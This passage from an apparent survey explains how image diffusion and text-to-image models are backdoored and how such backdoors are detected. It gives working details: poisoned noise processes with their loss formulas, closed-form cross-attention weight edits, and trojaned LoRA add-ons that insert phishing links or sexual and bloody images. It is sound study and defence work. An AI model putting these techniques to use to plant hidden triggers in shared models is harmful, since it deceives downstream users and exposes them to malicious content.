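which is the usual formula applied to the picture $y - r$. A single step follows the same pattern. If $\alpha_t$ is a number slightly below 1 for each step, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these numbers up to step $t$, then

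$$x'_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x'_{t-1} + (1 - \sqrt{\alpha_t})\, r + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, \epsilon_t$$

Each step therefore adds a little of the triggered image along with a little noise.

The attacker doesn't change the program that later generates images, so the network's output has to make that program follow the shifted process backwards. From a noisy image $x_t$, the program computes the average of the next, slightly cleaner image as

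$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1 - \alpha_t}{\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}}\, \epsilon_\theta\right)$$

For the shifted process, the correct average is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x'_t - (1 - \sqrt{\alpha_t})\, r - \frac{1 - \alpha_t}{\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}}\, \epsilon\right)$$

The two agree if the network outputs $\epsilon + k_t r$, where

$$k_t = \frac{(1 - \sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}}{1 - \alpha_t} = \frac{\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}}{1 + \sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

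In other words, the network has to output the true noise plus some of the triggered image, so that the program removes both. Because $\alpha_t$ is close to 1, $k_t$ rises from almost 0 at the cleanest steps to about 0.5 at the noisiest. The loss for each sample is

$$\text{clean: } \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2 \qquad \text{poisoned: } \|\epsilon + k_t r - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t, t)\|^2$$

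The clean part provides stealth and the poisoned part provides fidelity, as in the attacks on GANs.

Chou and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity faces at 256 by 256 pixels. In one example, a model produced normal faces from ordinary noise but a picture of a cat when the noise contained a pair of eyeglasses. A poisoning rate of 5% was enough to implant the backdoor. A few epochs (passes through the data) of fine-tuning could also implant it in a clean model that was already trained.

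Two attacks from 2023 generalised the method. TrojDiff widened the choice of target. According to Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, its triggers can produce one particular picture, images of a chosen class, or images unlike the training data. VillanDiffusion brought the different versions into one framework, which Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, write as

$$x'_t = a(t)\, y + b(t)\, \epsilon + c(t)\, \delta$$

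where $\delta$ is the trigger and the three schedules depend on the type of model. BadDiffusion is the case with $a = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, $b = \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}$ and $c = 1 - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$.

The framework also has to work with different samplers, the programs that turn noise into an image. The value of $k_t$ above is correct for a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. For DDIM, a faster sampler that can run without adding fresh noise, the same algebra gives a value about twice as large. Wang and colleagues report that VillanDiffusion's backdoors still remained stable across samplers and noise schedules.

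### Does altering the data suffice?

*Backdoor Sentinel* describes BadDiffusion as data poisoning, but Chou and colleagues say the attack requires changing both the data and the diffusion steps. An attacker with access to the dataset could add the target picture and the triggered images, but only someone who controls the training program can mix them into $x'_t$ and add $k_t r$ to the correct answer.

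If an attacker adds only cat pictures to a dataset of faces, the training program mixes them with standard random noise, just as it does the faces. The network is never trained to turn noise containing eyeglasses into a cat. By the mixture argument, it will produce cats about as often as they occur in the data. A noise trigger in an unconditional diffusion model therefore requires logic corruption.

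In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023), Pan, Yao and colleagues left the noise process unchanged and poisoned only the training set, using patches and false labels as in *BadNets*. The resulting models generated images that didn't match the prompt. They also generated the patch more often than it occurred in the training data, an effect the researchers call trigger amplification. The patch appears in the output without anyone adding it to the noise.

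Training prompts come from the dataset, so an attacker who controls only the data can link a target output to a word or phrase. The attacks with captioned images described earlier, including Nightshade, did this with ordinary training. Altering the data is therefore enough for a trigger in the prompt or for damage without a trigger, but not for a trigger in the starting noise.

### TooBad and very low poisoning rates

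Attacks through the noise process usually poison 5–20% of the training data, according to *PureDiffusion* (2024), a paper on detecting them. Truong and Le reduced this considerably by choosing a better trigger. With an arbitrary trigger such as a stop sign, a clean model produces an image that has nothing to do with the target. They instead search for a trigger that already pushes a clean model towards the target, so that the later training has less to change. The search minimises

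$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|a(t)\, y + b(t)\, \epsilon - M_\theta(\epsilon + \delta, t)\|^2$$

where $M_\theta(\epsilon + \delta, t)$ is the image that the clean model has reached at step $t$ after starting from triggered noise. The attacker needs no training data for this search, only a copy of the victim model or a similar one.

The next table shows how often noise containing the trigger produced the target image, a fedora, after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. UIBDiffusion, a 2025 attack, uses a faint trigger derived from an image classifier.

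| Poisoning rate | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

TooBad succeeded 98% of the time against a latent diffusion model on CelebA-HQ at a 5% poisoning rate, compared with 32% and 19% for the other two methods. Score-based models, an earlier relative of today's diffusion models, were harder to attack: TooBad needed a 25% poisoning rate to reach 69% success, and the other two had no success at rates below 50%. The search took about five minutes and the fine-tuning about two hours, although at a 5% poisoning rate the backdoor was nearly complete after three to five of the 50 epochs. On ordinary noise, TooBad's models had the lowest FIDs of the three methods at poisoning rates between 0.2% and 5%.

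TooBad's low poisoning rates matter less than they seem to, because the attacker fine-tunes the model with an altered noise process and then publishes it. This attacker can poison as much of the data as they like, and whoever downloads the model never sees that data. A low rate mainly reduces computation. It would be a more serious finding if the attack worked for someone who could only contribute data, but the attack uses VillanDiffusion's changes to training.

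The trigger's faintness raises a separate question. To hide it, Truong and Le let it change at most a fifth of the numbers in the starting noise, each by at most 0.15. For CIFAR-10, the noise consists of 3,072 numbers with a standard deviation of 1, so the length of the trigger is at most

$$0.15 \times \sqrt{0.2 \times 3{,}072} \approx 3.7$$

Along the trigger's direction, ordinary and triggered noise form two overlapping bell curves with centres 3.7 standard deviations apart. If the limits were applied in the main tests, any model that produces the fedora from 98% of triggered noise samples must also produce it from about 5% of ordinary ones. That rate would be easy to notice, so counting fedoras among the ordinary outputs would test stealth better than FID does.

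### From prompt to image

A text-to-image model gives an attacker several other places to plant a backdoor. A text encoder first turns each token of the prompt into a vector $c$. The denoising network then uses these vectors in its cross-attention layers, where it multiplies each one by two weight matrices to get a key and a value:

$$K = W_k c, \qquad V = W_v c$$

Every region of the image compares its own features with the keys to determine how much of each token's value to take in.

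BadT2I (2023) poisons captioned training images so that the model learns to generate the attacker's content when a caption contains a certain word. In principle, the attacker needs access only to the training data.

*Rickrolling the Artist* (2023) fine-tunes only the text encoder. According to the summary in *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), training minimises $\|h(p^\tau) - h(c_t)\|^2$, the distance between the encoder's output for a prompt with the trigger and its output for the attacker's target concept. The rest of the model is unchanged and generates images from the corrupted encoder's output.

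**The cross-attention weights.** EvilEdit (2024) changes $W_k$ and $W_v$ directly, without training or data. The simplest edit of this kind shows why that is possible. If $c_{tr}$ is the vector for the trigger and $c_{ta}$ the vector for the target, the attacker can replace a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{W(c_{ta} - c_{tr})\, c_{tr}^T}{\|c_{tr}\|^2}$$

Then $W' c_{tr} = W c_{ta}$, so the layer now produces the output for the trigger that it used to produce for the target. For any other vector $c$, the edit changes the output in proportion to the overlap $c_{tr}^T c$, so it somewhat distorts the output for words similar to the trigger and has no effect on words whose vectors are orthogonal to the trigger's.

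Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested these attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They measured FID with 5,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. The last row shows their own attack, SemBD.

| Attack | What it changes | Success | FID without trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 24.49 |
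| BadT2I | Denoising network, through training pairs | 53.6% | 24.43 |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoising network | 90.8% | 24.48 |
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | Text encoder | 97.6% | 24.81 |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention weights | 100% | 24.21 |
| SemBD | Cross-attention weights | 100% | 23.83 |

Every FID is within 0.7 of the clean model's, so a user who checked only FID would accept any of these models. The success rates depend heavily on the test conditions. VillanDiffusion, which scored 90.8% here, scored 0% in the human ratings in *Awakening the Hydra* and at most 7.2% in tests with small add-on files. In all these comparisons, researchers tested a rival method against their own, often under conditions the older attack wasn't designed for.

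### Shared add-on files

Many people customise an image model with a LoRA file (low-rank adaptation) instead of training the whole model. The file stores a change to each affected weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, so the user's model computes with

$$W + \alpha B A$$

where the user sets the strength $\alpha$. Such files usually take up 2 to 200 megabytes, and people share them on public platforms, combine several at once and upload the results. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind SemBD) cite an estimate that users of one platform, Civitai, trained 868,069 of these files in a month.

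The attacker in this study publishes a poisoned imitation of a popular add-on, without touching the base model or anyone else's data. In one type of attack, an ordinary word such as "sportswear" makes a company's logo or a phishing link appear in the picture. The attacker uses the original add-on to generate fewer than 20 example images, adds the logo or link to copies of them, and trains the imitation on both sets. In the other type, a secret key makes the add-on produce sexual or bloody images. The attacker edits attention weights, much as in EvilEdit, so that the key has the same effect as a forbidden word.

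A backdoor in an add-on has to keep working when other people use the add-on with different base models, at different strengths or in combination with other add-ons. To prepare for this, the researchers began each training update by moving the add-on's weights a small distance in the direction that raised the loss most, then computed the update from there. This favours solutions that still work after the weights have shifted a little.

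The tests covered five add-ons for each of four kinds of content. When a prompt contained both the hijacked word and the add-on's own style word, the logo or link appeared in 86–98% of images. The secret key worked 85–100% of the time. Without a trigger, the malicious content appeared in at most 6% of images. Combining a poisoned add-on with a clean one weakened the link attack only when the clean one had more weight. When the clean one had 1.5 times the weight, success fell from 97–99% to 73%.

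Older attacks adapted to the same small add-on files almost never worked, but they had only 50 training samples, 20% of them poisoned. The FIDs are not very informative either, because two sets of images from the same clean add-on, generated with different random seeds, had an FID of 186, and poisoned add-ons scored both above and below that.

The researchers also ran private test copies on two sharing platforms, where the backdoors still worked, and reported the problem to the platforms. They compare the threat to a virus because people who combine add-ons pass the backdoor on, but their evidence for actual spread is limited. In a pilot, imitations of popular add-ons attracted more than 100 downloads within a day. This shows that strangers will try a new file, but not that a backdoor moves from one user's work to another's.

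### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger word has to be in the prompt, and a defender can look for it by trying many words. SemBD instead uses the meaning of the prompt as the trigger, in the form of a scene with a subject, an action, an object and a place, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. Different descriptions of the scene activate the same backdoor, including "Across the yard, a cat gracefully pursued the butterfly".

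The attacker writes 11 versions of the scene and adjusts $W_k$ and $W_v$ until all of them produce the same keys and values as the target prompt does in a clean model. Prompts with similar meanings have similar vectors, so the edit also covers versions the attacker never wrote. A second term in the loss keeps the keys and values of fragments of the trigger sentences unchanged, so that the model responds only to the complete scene.

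In tests with 100 new versions written by GPT-5, the attack succeeded every time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Over five pairs of scenes and targets, it averaged 99.9% on that model and 99.6% on SDXL. Without the second term, incomplete scenes set off the backdoor about 80% of the time. The term helped considerably, but not equally for all prompts:

| What the prompt leaves out | False activation, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | False activation, SDXL |
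| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object | 3.0% | 0% |
| Place | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two of the four | 0% | 2.0% |

People could type such prompts by accident. Someone who asks SDXL for a cat chasing a butterfly, without mentioning a garden, could get the attacker's picture almost a third of the time. The attacker therefore has to choose a scene that few people would ask for, and so loses part of the advantage over using a rare word. The attacker also needs access to the weights, so the attack works only if the victim downloads the attacker's model.

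### Many backdoors in one model

People often modify a published model and publish it again, so one model could collect backdoors from several attackers. *Awakening the Hydra* tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with eight attackers. Each attacker fine-tuned the previous attacker's model, and together they implanted between 50 and 500 backdoors. When a trigger word was present, each backdoor replaced one concept with another, such as sunglasses with a sandwich.

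The next table gives results for concepts from the LAION image collection. Success and accuracy come from human ratings. Accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that still produced a correct image. The clean model's FID was 18.7.

| Attack | Success, 50 and 500 backdoors | Accuracy, 50 and 500 | FID, 50 and 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EvilEdit | 78%, 26% | 60%, 22% | 40.1, 80.9 |
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | 74%, 63% | 91%, 81% | 21.4, 22.5 |
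| Nightshade | 82%, 87% | 83%, 59% | 22.1, 21.6 |
| Hydra | 99%, 98% | 98%, 97% | 18.9, 20.1 |

EvilEdit did worst, which fits the formula for a weight edit. Each edit disturbs other words only in proportion to their overlap with the trigger, but the small disturbances from hundreds of edits add up and damage both the output for ordinary prompts and the earlier backdoors.

Hydra, the paper's own attack, reduces this interference by searching a list of rare words for triggers that move the source concept towards the target and have little effect on other prompts. It also trains on harmless captions with the trigger inserted and their images unchanged. Like the negative examples in the traffic-light attack, these teach the model that the trigger matters only beside its own concept. With a random trigger, the success rate was still 92.5%, but accuracy on ordinary prompts dropped from 98.3% to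 45.3%.

A Hydra backdoor also survived when attackers using five other methods later modified the model, though its success rate fell from 98.8% to 89.2%. Results were less regular on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where accuracy on ordinary prompts was 62.5% with 50 backdoors and 91.6% with 500. More backdoors should not improve a model, so something other than their number must have affected the ratings. Each rating came from a single person, who judged 100 images per model.

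The attackers in these tests have the model's weights and control its fine-tuning. Hydra adds a temporary classifier and another loss to the text encoder's training, so poisoned pairs alone are not enough to carry it out.

### Damage to prompts without a trigger

An attack on the text encoder can also spoil the images generated from prompts that contain no trigger. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, used the method from *Rickrolling the Artist* on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make a trigger produce black-and-white pictures. The poisoned model had trouble producing that style when users requested it without the trigger. For example, "a black and white photo of a cat" came out in colour.

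Chen and Zhu measured a prompt's drift as one minus the cosine similarity between its vectors from the clean and poisoned encoders, so a drift of 0 means the two vectors point in the same direction. They compared 120 prompts related to the target, such as "grayscale photo", with 120 neutral ones. The related prompts drifted 9.4 times as much as the neutral ones when the target was the black-and-white style and 3.2 times as much when it was blur, but only 1.5 times as much when it was a dog.

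They then scored the images against their prompts with an unmodified CLIP model. For some black-and-white prompts, the score fell by 0.10, or about a third, while scores for neutral prompts hardly changed. The difference between the groups was statistically significant ($p < 0.001$). The dog attack showed no significant difference on average ($p = 0.83$), although scores for the worst-affected prompts fell somewhat more than those for neutral ones.

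The explanation Chen and Zhu propose involves two competing goals. Training pulls many different triggered prompts towards the target, while a second term in the loss keeps ordinary prompts where they were. The target itself hardly moves, but the region around it has to make room. If $\Delta f(x)$ is the drift of prompt $x$ and $x_0$ is the target, then for a nearby prompt

$$\Delta f(x_0 + \delta) \approx \Delta f(x_0) + J\delta$$

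where the matrix $J$ describes how quickly the drift changes as the wording moves away from the target. The first term is small, so $J\delta$ accounts for most of the drift. In their measurements, this change was larger near the target style than elsewhere and concentrated in a few directions.

Earlier tests missed the damage because they averaged over general prompts, few of which ask for a black-and-white picture. In the original work on this attack, the average match between image and prompt fell only from about 0.30 to 0.28. The near-perfect FIDs in the SemBD paper's comparison have the same weakness. Removing the trigger doesn't repair the drift, since the affected prompts never contained it. The damage depends on the method. When Chen and Zhu trained only the encoder's vector for one new word, related and neutral prompts scored almost the same.

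Drift makes a backdoor somewhat less stealthy, and a user might notice that one style no longer works. But finished models have many weaknesses even without an attack, so the user may not suspect one.

### Poisoned synthetic training data

The attacker normally can't influence a diffusion model's starting noise, so attacks through the noise process have the same problem as triggers in a GAN's latent code. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) argue that such attacks therefore have little practical value. They propose a backdoor that ordinary noise occasionally activates. The victim uses the poisoned model to make training images for a classifier, so a few bad images among thousands can be enough to corrupt the classifier.

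The attacker trains and publishes a model that generates images of a requested class. For one class, the victim class, the model sometimes produces a picture with a magenta square. This happens when the noise resembles the trigger, a pattern covering only 4 by 4 values, which is small enough for random noise to resemble occasionally. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, ordinary noise activated a 4 by 4 trigger about 15% of the time and an 8 by 8 trigger about 1% of the time. The other classes stay clean because training also pairs them with the trigger but uses normal images as their targets.

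The attack also limits the trigger to part of the process. In the main tests, training adds it only between steps 750 and 250 of 1,000, so the model behaves normally during the first quarter of image generation. Triggers in the first half or the middle of generation worked well, but those in the last half mostly failed, probably because the image is by then too far along for its content to change.

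Aiken and colleagues used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CALISA, their own set of Canadian and US signs with 40 classes of 1,000 images. The models filled in a blank area of an existing picture. The researchers then trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the generated images in three versions of the attack:

- In the one-to-one version, the square teaches the classifier to mistake one class for another.
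- In the same-class version, the square appears on correctly labelled images, and the classifier learns to treat it as a sign of that class.
- In the all-to-one version, the square makes the classifier assign any image to the victim class.

The table gives results for images made from ordinary noise with DDPM, the standard slow sampler. Success is how often the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to test images with the square.

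| Data set | Version | Victim-class images with the backdoor | Success against the classifier | Change in accuracy on clean images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | One-to-one | 28.5% | 90.6% | −1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Same-class | 8.8% | 96.5% | −1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-one | 15.0% | 95.0% | −1.3 |
| GTSRB | One-to-one | 22.3% | 80.3% | −0.4 |
| GTSRB | Same-class | 11.5% | 28.4% | +0.1 |
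| GTSRB | All-to-one | 6.2% | 98.5% | −0.6 |
| CALISA | One-to-one | 2.7% | 100% | −0.7 |
| CALISA | Same-class | 11.7% | 64.4% | −0.9 |
| CALISA | All-to-one | 18.4% | 86.9% | −0.7 |

(The paper's text mentions a loss of about 12% on CIFAR-10, but its table shows these much smaller losses.)

The generators' FIDs changed by −1.8 to +3.2 across both samplers. With DDIM, success rates against the classifiers ranged from 18% to 99%, and the same-class version on GTSRB again had the lowest.

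The most striking result is the one-to-one result for CALISA, where the classifier failed on every test image with the square. Only about 27 of the 1,000 images generated for the victim class were bad (2.7%), or 0.07% of the 40,000 images in the whole training set. With DDIM, a slightly higher share of 3.9% led to only 54% success, so the share of bad images doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

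Anyone who looked through the generated signs would easily notice the magenta square on some of them. Aiken and colleagues chose it so that a program could count the backdoored images, and they note that a real attacker could use something subtler. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker must also show the square to the finished classifier, for instance by putting a sticker on a real sign, as Gu and colleagues did with a Post-it note.

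It is unclear how much the trigger in the noise adds to this attack, which aims to make some percentage of one class come out wrong when the user draws ordinary noise. By the mixture argument, an attacker could get roughly the same result by adding that percentage of bad images to the class and training normally. The trigger amplification that Pan and colleagues observed might even increase the share of bad outputs. If this simpler attack worked as well, an attacker would need access only to the generator's training set to poison the synthetic data. A direct comparison would show whether altering the noise process gives the attacker better control over how often the bad images appear.

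## Detecting and removing the effects of poisoning

A company that trains its own model can check the training data, which can reveal injection and manipulation. A company that downloads a finished model can check only its weights and output, and a customer who uses a model through a website can check only the output. Checking the weights or output can in principle reveal logic corruption as well, because all three kinds of attack change the weights, but the signs are harder to recognise than in the data.

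### Checking the data

A provenance record lists where each sample came from, when a company collected it and who has handled it since. The record doesn't show whether a sample is malicious, but if the company discovers that one contributor uploaded doctored photographs, it can use the record to find and remove everything else from that contributor. The company can also limit how much any single source adds to the dataset, although an attacker may get around this by using many accounts.

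A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single pixel produces a different string. Someone who publishes a dataset as a list of web links can include a hash for every image, so that developers can discard any download that doesn't match. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces the pictures on it. A company can also keep hashes of its own files to find samples that an intruder has altered, provided that the intruder can't rewrite the hashes too. But a hash doesn't help if the sample was already malicious when the publisher computed the hash. Requiring an exact match also rejects good images that a website has resized or compressed again.

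Filters that examine the content of samples vary in effectiveness. Checking captions against images catches most crude mismatches, but in tests of Nightshade it missed about half of the poisoned images that still appeared to match their captions. Programs such as LightShed, which detect the protective changes artists make to their images, do much better.

People who look through the data may also miss the poison. Ding and colleagues altered 10% of the pairs in an attack on the raindrop model, hiding one traffic light per image where viewers were likely to ignore it. The attack worked about as well as when the lights were pasted at random, with a by-product change in SSIM of 64.0% compared with 65.6%. They did not test whether human inspectors overlooked the lights.

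One proposed defence is to train on random crops of a fixed size, preferably from near the centre of each image. Image-translation models can learn from small pieces because they learn how to change an image rather than what the whole scene means. Lights hidden near the border then have less effect, so the attacker has to alter more pairs. Cropping also separates lights from triggers. If a crop covers a quarter of the image, it includes a pasted light about one time in four, but it includes both a light and an independently placed trigger only about one time in sixteen. The attacker can put them side by side, but this makes them easier to notice.

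Ding and colleagues also suggest flipping images and swapping colour channels. Swapping red and green, for instance, would make some of the attacker's examples teach the model to turn green lights red. But in preliminary tests of the cropping defence, the researchers could still teach some models a second task without much more poison.

None of these checks can reveal a changed loss function. What a model learns depends on how the training program uses each sample, so a genuine dataset can still produce a poisoned model, as in Salem and colleagues' attack on autoencoders. Discovering such a change requires inspecting the program that actually ran. People who download models usually can't do that, and *Backdoor Sentinel*, by Wang and colleagues, describes the difficulty of verifying how a model was trained as a serious risk.

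### Defences designed for classifiers

Ding and colleagues tested their attack on image translation against two defences that work on classifiers. The first, fine-pruning, removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data and then retrains the rest. The idea is that a backdoor relies on neurons that the normal task hardly uses.

Pruning made the model worse at removing raindrops, and it didn't fully remove the second task. Some red lights came out black instead of green, which is also dangerous because a car's software could miss the light. Fine-pruning also required much more computation than it does for a classifier, and it needed verified clean data that a defender may not have.

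The other defence, activation clustering, records the values in one of the network's last layers for every training sample and sorts the samples into two groups. A classifier assigns the label "speed limit" to a mislabelled stop sign for a different reason than to a real speed-limit sign, so the poisoned samples tend to end up in the same group. In the generative model, each group contained about half of the poisoned pairs, which is what random sorting would produce. One likely reason is that the pasted lights cover so little of each image that the rest of the scene determines the grouping.

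The method also needed 40 GB of memory for a dataset of 800 pairs, or 50 MB per pair, because the layers of an image generator hold large arrays instead of short lists of features. At that rate, a million pairs would need 50 TB. A defender could store smaller summaries, but might lose the small differences that the poison causes.

### Inspecting the weights

For downloaded generators, Rawat and colleagues recommend looking for unusual structure. Two parallel paths that meet at a branch suggest that someone has added a second generator. A more subtle sign is a weight matrix with large blocks of zeros:

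$$\begin{pmatrix} W & 0 \\ 0 & W^* \end{pmatrix}$$

Zero weights between two groups of units in neighbouring layers mean that the groups don't exchange signals. ReX, the attack that adds new units beside frozen ones, creates this pattern, which revealed the attack in the small image generators. Other warning signs are more units than the task should require, units that stay inactive on ordinary latent codes, and very large bias values, which an attacker may need if the trigger lies far outside the normal range.

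This inspection is less useful for StyleGAN. The layer the attackers added connects every input to every output, so its weights contain no blocks of zeros. Rawat and colleagues conclude that only searching the model's outputs seems able to find this backdoor, although comparing the model with the published architecture would also reveal it.

ReD retrains the existing weights, so it leaves no structural trace. If the original model is public, comparing hashes shows whether a copy is identical to it. But a different hash is weak evidence of poisoning, because people modify models for many harmless reasons.

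### Sampling and searching the outputs

A GAN with a trigger $z^*$ among the ordinary codes must, as mentioned earlier, sometimes produce abnormal output by accident. This follows if every malicious output differs from every normal one by at least $\epsilon$. Because the generator $G^*$ is continuous, there is then some distance $\delta$ such that

$$\|z - z^*\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|G^*(z) - G^*(z^*)\| < \epsilon$$

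Therefore, no code within $\delta$ of the trigger can give a normal output. These codes form a small ball around the trigger, and any such ball has a positive probability under a Gaussian distribution.

This probability can be so small that the leak is useless for detection. Rawat and colleagues imagine a trigger whose values are all positive and a backdoor so badly contained that every code with only positive values gives abnormal output. Each random value is positive half the time, so with 128 values per code the chance of drawing such a code is

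$$2^{-128} \approx 3 \times 10^{-39}$$

A defender who generated a billion pictures per second would have to wait about $10^{22}$ years on average.

Rawat and colleagues compared two ways of looking for the devil's face in their backdoored generators. In the first, they drew a million random codes and recorded the smallest squared distance between any output and the devil's face. In the second, they searched directly for the code that best reproduces the face:

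$$\min_z \|G^*(z) - x_{target}\|^2$$

The search starts from a random code and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the distance. They ran it from five starting points.

| Generator | Digits, best of a million | Digits, search | CIFAR-10, best of a million | CIFAR-10, search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1,820 | 821 | 1,078 | 263 |
| Two discriminators | 1,824 | 0.08 | 337 | 0.22 |
| TrAIL | 882 | 0.10 | 857 | 0.51 |
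| ReD | 1,814 | 0.002 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 1,814 | 816 | 1,078 | 363 |

Random sampling never produced anything that resembled the face, even in the three cases where the distance was clearly below the clean model's. The search found an almost perfect copy of the face in every generator except those attacked with ReX, where it did about as well as on a clean model or worse. The researchers suspect that ReX's separate groups of units weaken the gradients that guide the search. Searching for codes that strongly activate the added units worked better, but a defender would first have to know which units were added. In a small VAE, the ordinary search did find the ReX backdoor.

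A practical weakness of the search is that the defender has to guess $x_{target}$, the output the attacker wants the model to produce. A search for a devil's face can't be expected to find a stop sign. Rawat and colleagues suggest that a defender without a guess could look for outputs unlike the training data or the generator's usual pictures, but they give no results for this. Such a search might also find strange outputs in clean models, as Pasquini and colleagues' evasion attack did.

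Defenders who have only the outputs can't run the search efficiently, because it needs gradients from inside the model. They also can't detect a bypass, which leaves ordinary outputs exactly as they were. (The continuity argument doesn't apply to a bypass, because its switch makes the output jump.)

Rawat and colleagues add two precautions against attacks that depend on the latent code. Users should control their own random number generator, so that an attacker can't predict the codes. They should also be suspicious if a model's supplier recommends an unusual distribution of codes, because an attacker could hide a trigger in a gap that random sampling never reaches.

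### Triggers in a diffusion model's noise

For a diffusion model with a trigger in its starting noise, a defender can try to reconstruct the trigger, which researchers call trigger inversion. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) treats trigger inversion and weight analysis as the two main approaches to detection. In *TERD*, Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed a version of trigger inversion that works against several attacks with different noise processes.

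The difficulty is that the backdoored network outputs the noise plus some multiple of the trigger, and the defender doesn't know the multiple. TERD removes it by subtraction. It adds the same trial trigger $r$ to two noisy images with different noise, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, and compares the network's two outputs. The search minimises

$$\big\|\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{(1)}, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^{(2)}, t)] - (\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2)\,\big\| - \lambda \|r\|$$

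If $r$ is the real trigger, the unknown term is the same in both outputs and cancels, so the first part is small. The second part rewards larger triggers, since $r = 0$ would otherwise be an easy solution. On a clean model, the search still ends with $r$ close to zero.

The defender also doesn't know the attacker's picture, which forms part of $x_t$. The picture contributes almost nothing at the noisiest steps, so TERD begins there and replaces it with random noise. It then uses the estimated trigger to generate an approximate picture, and uses that picture to refine the estimate. To decide whether a model has a backdoor, TERD measures how far the reconstructed trigger would shift the distribution of the noise. It can also check individual inputs by calculating whether each noise sample is more likely with the trigger or without it.

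In tests with 100 clean models and 120 backdoored with the BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion attacks, TERD classified every model and every noise sample correctly. It did equally well on larger pictures of faces. In the TrojDiff test, an older method, Elijah, classified every model the same way, whether clean or backdoored. Reconstructing a trigger took 11 to 24 minutes on one GPU, while training the models took 30 to 54 hours.

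TERD became less reliable when Mo and colleagues scaled TrojDiff's trigger down to a tenth of its strength, but the attack then damaged ordinary images too, because triggered and ordinary noise overlapped.

The test predates TooBad, an attack that limits its trigger to a length of at most 3.7 on CIFAR-10. At that length, even a defender who knew the trigger exactly would misjudge about 3% of noise samples, so TERD's perfect score for individual inputs can't extend to triggers this faint. TERD might still recognise the model as backdoored, but that needs testing.

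### Triggers in prompts

TERD doesn't cover triggers in prompts. Later results don't support Mo and colleagues' view that these are easy to defend against by cleaning the text encoder or by human inspection. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's cross-attention to map where each token influences the image. In a normal prompt, the maps for "cat" and "tree" cover the cat and the tree. When a prompt contains a trigger, the maps for the other words start to look like the trigger's map.

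T2IShield's simpler test measures how much the maps differ from their average $\bar M$:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \|M^{(i)} - \bar M\|$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens. It flags a prompt if $F$ is below 2.5. A second test compares the maps in more detail, using their covariances and a classifier trained on clean and triggered prompts. Both take a small fraction of a second, compared with about 14 seconds to generate the image.

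The researchers evaluated both tests on *Rickrolling the Artist* and VillanDiffusion, using triggers that had not appeared in the training prompts. The detailed test had an average F1 score of 88.9%. (F1 combines the share of triggered prompts that a test flags with the share of flagged prompts that are in fact triggered.) The simple test scored 95.0% on *Rickrolling the Artist* but only 78.0% on VillanDiffusion, where it flagged 95.8% of triggered prompts but a third of the prompts it flagged were clean. If the VillanDiffusion prompts were half clean and half triggered, as in the complete test set, it flagged about half of the clean ones.

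T2IShield can also find the trigger within a suspicious prompt. It splits the prompt in two, generates a picture from each half and keeps the half whose picture resembles the original, repeating this until one token is left. The method had an F1 score of 86.4% and took about 39 seconds per prompt. It would probably fail against SemBD, whose trigger is a complete scene, because neither half of the sentence describes that scene.

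*Backdoor Sentinel* introduced a detector that monitors the noise estimates during generation. On ordinary prompts, the estimate changes little from one step to the next. A trigger pulls the image away from its normal course, which causes a jump at certain steps. The detector, TNC-Detect (for "temporal noise consistency"), computes the mean squared difference between neighbouring estimates:

$$TNC_t = \text{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t, \hat\epsilon_{t-1})$$

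The detector flags a prompt if the measured value exceeds $\mu_t + k_t\sigma_t$ at any step it checks. The mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ come from 500 clean prompts, and $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 to 6. The limit is tighter at steps where the values normally vary a lot and looser where they are stable, which reduces false alarms. An auditor needs only a log of the noise estimates, so a company can have its model checked without handing over the weights.

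Wang and colleagues compared this detector with earlier ones on Stable Diffusion 1.4. UFID needs only output images. According to *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), UFID generates several variations and measures how similar they are. NaviT2I masks parts of the prompt and checks for large changes in the network's activity at the first step. The DreamBooth attack plants its backdoor during fine-tuning on a few images. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each detector classified correctly.

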